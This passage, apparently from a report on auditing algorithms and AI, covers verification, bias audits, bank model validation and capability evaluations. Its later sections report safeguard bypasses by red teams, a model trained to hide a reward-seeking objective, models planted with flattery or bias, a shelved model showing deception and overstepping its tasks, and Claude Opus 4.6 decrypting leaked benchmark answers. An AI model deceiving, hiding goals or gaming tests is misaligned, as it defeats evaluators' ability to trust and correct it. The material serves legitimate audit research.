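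Two findings needed more than a check of IT controls. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The Court said this could lead to discrimination. The police did not check their crime-prediction system for bias. Both findings concern missing checks and do not show whether the algorithms were biased.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The Court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

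The Court has kept auditing algorithms, checking three a year as part of its annual audit of the government, according to a minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court asked 70 organisations which AI systems they used or had used, and they listed 433. For more than half of these, they had not weighed the risks against the benefits, and only 5 per cent were in the government's public register of algorithms. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

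In February 2026 justice inspectors, who are separate from the Court, criticised the Dutch probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to estimate the risk of reoffending. The service used the algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the biggest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The first reports appeared in late 2024. The audits cover AI because platforms use it to recommend posts and moderate content, and the Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks that such systems create. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and the fee must not depend on the result.

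The auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and gives an overall opinion on the same scale. If the overall opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit report.

Under the European Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a 98 per cent chance of meeting each of 50 audited duties, independently of the others, would have about a 36 per cent chance of avoiding a negative opinion. Readers therefore have to check the conclusions on each duty to see whether the platform failed one or many.

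The quality of those conclusions depends on the criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits*, which predates the first reports, requires criteria that an auditor can observe and judge unambiguously. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has published its terms of use, but it is much harder to judge whether the platform has been diligent enough in assessing its effects on public debate. The Commission's rules include examples of audit tests and require auditors to analyse the risk of a wrong conclusion before choosing their methods. But the platform supplies the benchmarks for judging its own compliance, and an auditor who has no better ones may adopt them.

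*A Framework for Assurance Audits* also warns of what Michael Power called the "regress of mistrust". If outsiders can't see how an auditor reached a conclusion, they have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and may then want someone to audit the auditor. Publishing audit reports helps only if they describe the tests in enough detail for readers to judge them.

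## How computational models are verified and tested

To find out how often the triage assistant misjudges a patient, someone has to compare what the system does with a specification, which is a statement of what it should do. Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO certificate would give the hospital that error rate.

### Proofs and tests

Unlike a proof, which covers every input that the specification permits, a test covers only a sample, and the tester has to infer how the system would behave on the rest.

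Suppose the firm's software must turn a whole number x into an urgency level from 1 to 5, and a programmer writes max(1, min(5, x)). The expression min(5, x) never exceeds 5, and taking the maximum with 1 raises anything below 1 to 1 and leaves other values unchanged. Anyone reading the code can therefore tell, without running it, that the result is between 1 and 5 for every x. Testing every input is practical only when there are few. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years.

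In formal verification, people or programs write proofs of a system's correctness in a mathematical language that a computer can check. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system, which may leave out something about the real machine. Engineers still test software they have proved correct, partly because a test runs the real system.

### Knowing the right answer

A tester needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which software engineers call an oracle. Crashes are easy to judge, because a crash is wrong whatever the input was. Fuzzing tools therefore feed a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and check whether it crashes.

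Many errors cause no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them. If the triage software filed one patient's advice under another patient's name, it would keep running normally.

The oracle for the assistant's advice could be a panel of doctors who read each description and choose an urgency level. But doctors disagree, and a panel that sees only the description may miss the same things as the assistant. The patient's eventual diagnosis is better evidence, but hospitals often have no diagnosis for people who went home and never came back. Some of them may have gone home because the assistant understated the urgency.

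Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids part of this problem by comparing a program's outputs with each other. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 0.7 and π − 0.7. Similarly, the assistant should assign the same urgency if a patient lists the same symptoms in a different order or reports a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the tester can find a fault without asking a doctor for the correct answer.

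An assistant that told every patient to wait until Monday would pass both checks. The tester can also choose a bad rule that seems reasonable, such as that an extra symptom should never lower the urgency. Chest pain is usually less alarming if pressing on the ribs makes it worse.

### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers who verify neural networks most often try to prove a property called local robustness. Let f(x) be the class that a network assigns to an input x, and choose a small distance ε. The network is robust at x if:

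for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

For a photograph, the distance might be the largest change to any one pixel. Robustness then means that no combination of tiny pixel changes to a picture of a stop sign makes the network classify it as a different sign.

The formula doesn't require f(x) to be correct. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe point out in *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that a robust network may give the same wrong answer throughout the region. The proof also doesn't cover inputs further away than ε. They suspect that researchers study small changes because these are easy to formalise, while engineers of critical systems want a network that performs as well in use as it did in training. With text, even choosing a distance is hard, because "chest pain" and "no chest pain" differ by one word but the assistant should treat them differently.

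In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that a tool called Reluplex could prove properties of neural networks built for practical use. They applied it to ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The system used 45 small networks. Each took five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scored five possible instructions. For 42 of the networks, the team proved that the advice would never be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within a set range of distances and speeds. They also found inputs for which some networks broke other rules.

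Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that output the larger of their input and zero. Once we fix which of the two each unit outputs, the network becomes a set of linear equations that standard methods can solve. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by leaving this choice open for each unit until the calculation requires it.

Many later tools calculate bounds instead. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each pass x on unchanged, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. A tool that bounds each unit separately uses only the fact that both lie between 0 and 1, so it calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1. If the specification requires an output below 0.6, this bound is too loose to prove that the network meets it. The tool can then split the range of x at 0.5. The difference can't exceed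 0.5 in either half, so the network meets the specification. In a hard problem, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the tool runs out of time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a yearly contest between tools that verify neural networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on a network's outputs, splits the problem into smaller cases, and runs on graphics chips. The networks in the contest varied greatly in their number of parameters, the values learned during training.

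| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Tools attempted networks of these sizes, but an attempt can end without an answer. For VGGNet16, the organisers set 18 problems, with an average limit of 20 minutes each. Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. A lattice network with 67 million parameters has only two inputs to split. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use the same basic design as language models, and that design is harder to bound. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the largest of those transformers. No current tool could prove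 a useful property of the triage firm's language model for every description a patient might type.

Verifiers can also be wrong. If a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers can check it by running the network on that input. A report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, so they deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the network's most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer acknowledges that such results are not proofs. An auditor who reads that a company has "verified" a network should ask whether its tool proves properties or only searches for violations.

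### Proofs about conventional software

Much more can be proved about conventional software than about trained neural networks. Programmers build conventional software from parts with known purposes, so verifiers can prove a property of each part and use it in the next proof. A trained network has few such parts. Even for conventional software, formal verification used to take experts years, so few projects could afford it.

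Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem took existing fuzz tests and turned each into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a program called Rocq checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

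The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some proofs therefore apply to code Claude had repaired, not to the version already in use.

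The guarantee covers 239 entry points, the places where a test program passes data to a library. It assumes a single-threaded program and a simplified model of the processor and operating system. As EconoTimes notes, the libraries may still have other bugs. For example, a library could return the wrong answer every time without crashing.

Any proof also depends on the software beneath it. In another project, AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The blogger at kirancodes.me then ran more than 105 million fuzz tests on it and found a memory bug in Lean's own runtime, the code that Lean programs need in order to run.

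### Why safe advice is hard to specify

In any program, a memory error is a read or write of memory that the program has no right to use, so the rule against it can be stated without knowing what the program is for. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, reminds enthusiasts in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that they need a property before they can verify it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that since AI has made proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty has become choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their employer sells verification, but the Anthropic project supports their argument, since Anthropic and Theorem could take their specifications from existing tests.

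No such tests exist for safe advice, because its safety depends on facts outside the program. Two patients may both type "tight chest since lunch", one with indigestion and the other with a heart attack. An assistant that gives the same answer to the same words will be wrong about one of them. Treating every tight chest as an emergency would leave staff with less time for people who are seriously ill.

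The firm could instead specify rates, for example that the assistant should miss no more than one in 100 emergencies and raise a false alarm for no more than one in ten of the other patients. Whether the assistant meets these rates depends on which patients use it and how they describe their symptoms. Nobody can deduce that from the code, so the evidence has to come from a sample of patients.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that much work on AI safety assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". They want each field to write its own measurable specifications, and auditors to keep estimating the risk that a deployed system is violating them.

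The firm can still prove some rules around the assistant. For example, it could write ordinary code that assigns the highest urgency whenever a patient's recorded oxygen level is below a fixed limit, whatever the language model outputs, and prove that the code always does so.

### What 300 test cases can show

Suppose the firm tests the assistant on 300 patients who had real emergencies, and it misses none. The formula for an audit sample without exceptions applies here, with missed emergencies in place of unapproved changes. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1 per cent. With no misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

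If the assistant misses three of the 300, the observed rate is 1 per cent, but the upper limit rises to about 2.6 per cent. For hospitals that see 5,000 emergencies a year, the higher limit would mean up to 130 missed emergencies, compared with about 50 if the assistant misses none of the 300.

The 300 cases must all be emergencies. If the firm tests 300 ordinary patients and only 15 of them have an emergency, a perfect score puts the miss rate below about 18 per cent. At that frequency, the firm would need about 6,000 patients to find 300 emergencies.

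The calculation also assumes that the firm draws the cases independently from real use. Textbook cases are usually clearer than what patients type. If the firm makes 300 cases by rewording ten real ones 30 times each, they may provide little more evidence than the original ten, which would put the limit near 26 per cent.

The model must stay unchanged as well. If the firm finds three misses, adjusts the assistant's instructions until it gets those cases right, then reports a perfect score on the same 300, the 1 per cent limit no longer applies. The adjustment may have fixed only those three cases, so the firm needs new test cases. It also needs new cases when the developer replaces the language model, although the old ones are still useful for catching errors that return.

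### Failures too rare to test for

A limit of 1 per cent would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls, where engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing can't establish such a rate. By the same formula, a tester would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years.

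Engineers had hoped to avoid such long testing by combining several programs. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the failures are independent enough would take as much testing as before. The objection also applies if the triage firm uses a second language model to check the first, especially if both were trained on similar text.

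Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did a similar calculation for driverless cars in 2016. Road accidents were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate for driverless cars was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

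Waymo's driverless taxis have travelled more than 100 million miles in American cities. The company's published analyses have found that the taxis have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for that distance to provide strong evidence about them, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, even 275 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three deaths, too few to tell whether a car is somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous than a human driver.

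Waymo also changed its software during that time, whereas Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes a constant rate of failure. Miles driven by an older version are evidence about the current one only if the updates added no new dangers. The average may understate how safe the cars have become, but it could also hide a recent update that made them less safe. A company that often changes its system therefore needs results for each version and a reason to think the older results still apply.

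### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long relied on models whose errors can lose them a great deal of money, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check these models. It called for three kinds of work, to be done by people outside the team that built the model.

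The first is a review of conceptual soundness, which examines the model's design, assumptions and data. If a bank trained its loan-default model only on years of economic growth, a reviewer would ask why it should work in a recession.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 320 did. If borrowers defaulted independently, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the reviewer must decide whether the model was wrong or the year was unusual.

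Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. A hospital could do the same by following up a random sample of the patients the assistant ranked as not urgent.

Verifying and testing a model depends on what regulators call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get the model changed. JPMorgan Chase had reviewers for this purpose, and in January 2012 they approved a new model of how much one of its trading portfolios could lose. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which roughly halved its estimate of volatility. According to the bank's 2013 report, the reviewers knew when they approved the model that staff were running the calculations by hand in spreadsheets. The bank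 lost about $6 billion on the portfolio in 2012.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge, but gives banks more freedom. It drops the call for a review of each model at least once a year and lets the timing depend on the model and its use. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

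The new guidance also covers models that banks buy. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. A hospital that buys the triage assistant is in much the same position.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and AI agents because regulators consider them new and fast-changing. Each bank must decide what controls to apply to them. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

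## Testing AI models for bias, capabilities and behaviour

Outsiders rarely have a bank's or hospital's records of what happened after a model gave its answer, but if they can use the model, they can still learn a good deal from its responses.

### Audits from the outside

In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed testing internet platforms much as social scientists test employers with invented résumés. The researcher sends a system many requests that differ in only one attribute and compares the outputs.

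Suppose a researcher gives the triage assistant 1,000 descriptions of chest pain twice, once for a man and once for a woman. The urgency level differs in 100 pairs, and in 80 of those it is lower for the woman. Random variation in the language model's answers would lower the level for men as often as for women, and would produce a split this uneven only about once in a billion tries. The assistant's answers may still be correct, because a patient's sex can matter to the diagnosis, whereas the name on a résumé should make no difference to how it is rated.

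Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading a platform's code would work as well. Programmers don't write a line that tells the system to discriminate, and harmful behaviour may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Even expert programmers publicly disagreed about what one published part of Reddit's ranking code did.

Researchers could also ask users what they saw, or download large numbers of pages, but they will struggle to tell what caused a difference unless they vary an attribute themselves. They can do this with automated accounts that pose as users. In 2014 using such accounts risked prosecution under American computer-crime law, so Sandvig and colleagues preferred to pay real people to make the requests. In 2020 a federal court ruled, in a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, that breaking a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under that law,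 though companies can still close the accounts.

Tests of language models that rank job applicants have given conflicting results. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan reported in 2024 that three models favoured résumés with white-associated names in 85 per cent of their tests. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that chat models favoured black and female candidates when the request included realistic details, such as a description of the company, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. An audit of one model in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about bias in other models or set-ups.

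Testers can also vary the apparent identity of the person asking. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be using them. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. An auditor who does not hide their role may therefore see slightly different behaviour from what a customer sees.

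### Gender Shades and later tests of face recognition

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known audit of this kind. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each photograph by sex and skin tone, and ran them through three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Microsoft's program misclassified about 6 per cent of the photographs overall, but 21 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

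Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test with two more companies and published the results in 2019.

| Company | Error rate, lighter-skinned men (2018 study) | Error rate, darker-skinned women (2018 study) | Error rate, darker-skinned women (2019 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
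| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first study had improved a lot, probably partly because of the publicity. Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those the three companies had started with. The second study used the same photographs as the first, so it may overstate how much the three companies' programs had improved on new faces.

Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification from its face-analysis service. Other audits have concentrated on programs that match a face to a person, where a mistake can lead police to the wrong suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

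In December 2025 the British government published a test of the program that police were using to search their national database. At one setting, the program wrongly returned a match for 0.04 per cent of white people who were not in the database, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of black people. The rate for black women was 9.9 per cent. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in independent tests.

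### The impact ratio

For hiring software, auditors often calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a program selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women for interviews:

- selection rate for men: 80 / 200 = 0.40
- selection rate for women: 60 / 200 = 0.30
- impact ratio for women: 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination.

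Chance could account for part of the gap. The difference between the two rates is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.047

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 1 to 19 points. A similar calculation for the ratio gives about 0.57 to 0.98. The program probably favours men, but the data are insufficient to show whether its true ratio is below 0.8. If it had selected 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval for the difference would run from 19 points in women's favour to 39 in men's.

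The ratio also doesn't show whether the program selects the right people. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the main question under US civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A program that tests lifting strength may have a low ratio for women and still be justified for a removal firm, but not for a bank.

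Even with plenty of data, auditors can reach opposite verdicts if they choose different criteria. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues note that an auditing tool confirmed both claims.

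In an invented example, a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups and rates 500 in the first group and 200 in the second as high risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of those rated high risk reoffend, as do 30 per cent of the rest, so a rating indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in either group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 450 | 360 |
| People who don't reoffend | 550 | 640 |
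| Of these, rated high risk | 200 (36%) | 80 (12.5%) |

People in the first group who never reoffend are almost three times as likely to get the high rating. The program will pass an audit that checks only what the rating means but fail one that compares these error rates.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that screen applicants or candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

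The auditor has to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The rules do not require figures on age or disability. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss bias in how employers use the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

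The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply. The city expected publicity to help applicants avoid biased employers and give employers a reason to buy fairer tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

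Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software, but only one needs an audit because it gives the output more weight.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how this worked for applicants. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the rules. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions,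 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits may also overrepresent favourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues, for the companion study *Auditing Work* (2024), that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, since a published one can become evidence in a discrimination case. After interviewing 16 people who worked with the law, Groves and colleagues concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

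Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is higher than Wright and colleagues' at least partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. If each ratio independently has a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one that low.

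Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Take the program that selected 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, and suppose that it also assessed 100 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 100 were women and the program rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 60 / 300, or 20 per cent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 160 / 300, or 53 per cent. The rate for men was 40 per cent, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

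Some audits had little to do with the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use test data when they lack enough real data, and in at least one audit the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, yet 75 per cent of the calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline about hiring tools never reached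 the right department.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, warns companies to expect tougher enforcement and advises them to list their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would put more audits on websites, but someone would still have to act on the low ratios. The obvious candidate is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Burrows, its former chair, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that disadvantage one group without a good reason.

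### Measuring what a model can do

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer may want to know whether it could help someone attack a company's network. A capability evaluation begins with tasks that require the skills needed for such an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

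The tester then chooses the model's instructions, tools and computing limit, and these choices can change the result a lot. A model that can't run commands can't break into a computer system, and one that runs out of computing time halfway might have succeeded with more. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, and a determined attacker might find a better one.

A computer can check whether the attack succeeded, so scoring is easier than for medical advice, which experts or another model would have to grade. Counting the steps completed also helps, because it measures how far a model got in a failed attempt. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

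Three successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate. This uncertainty matters when the tester compares the result with a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. The model would have to fail 14 times in a row for the developer to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 20 per cent, by the formula for a clean audit sample. Ten attempts would therefore be too few, even if the model failed them all.

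Even a precise success rate applies only to the test conditions. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the institute's result is weak evidence about how the model would do against a well-defended company.

Fixed sets of tasks also become too easy. The independent evaluator METR therefore estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. A model that fails half the time is unreliable for a company that needs every task done properly, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

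Capability evaluations are usually combined with adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model do things its developer has trained it to refuse. They might disguise a dangerous request as fiction or split it into harmless-looking parts. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported that its experts took 10 minutes to find a general method for getting dangerous biological advice from one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. Effort is a useful measure because a red team that finds nothing may have stopped too early.

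Poor test results can lead a developer to shelve a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI set the standards and made the decision itself, so this was an internal evaluation, not a third-party audit.

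### Searching for a hidden objective

In most evaluations, testers know what they are looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a harder test. Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it.

The hidden objective was to please a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs. They trained the language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and to conceal its objective. It also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective rather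 than just a list of habits.

Three of the teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data for suspicious documents and had the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective was less effective. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

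This is evidence that auditors need more access than a customer has, but one team's failure isn't enough to establish how much more. The task may also have been easier than a real audit because the training data included documents that explicitly described the flaws.

Anthropic has since given the same problem to AI agents. In July 2025 it reported that an agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. When another agent combined the results of many separate investigations, the figure rose to 42 per cent. Agents are cheap enough to run hundreds of times, so even a low success rate can be useful if people check the agents' findings.

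A larger test followed in 2026 with *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. The researchers gave an investigating agent different tools and compared how often it identified the planted behaviour. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, and it did best with tools that generated varied questions for the model. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A high score on planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can find faults that arise by accident in ordinary training.

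### Leaked questions and misleading tests

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include test questions and their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of unfamiliar questions, but 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 per cent. Testers can look for inflated scores like this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the results. They can also keep the test questions secret, though outsiders then can't check their quality.

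A model that can search the web during a test may find the answers even if the questions were kept out of its training data. In March 2026 Anthropic reported two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which published test a question came from, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. An auditor who looked only at the final answers would have marked both correct, so testers also need to read the record of what the model did.

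Companies were tuning products to tests long before language models. Vadlamani and colleagues mention a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on a software speed test, and the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars polluted less in laboratory tests than on the road. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked, partly to make such gaming harder.

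A test may also fail to measure what its name suggests, even when its questions have not leaked and no one has gamed it. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model tests in 2025 and found that many test makers claimed to measure broad abilities, such as reasoning, without clearly defining them. Only 16 per cent of the tests used statistical methods to compare models.

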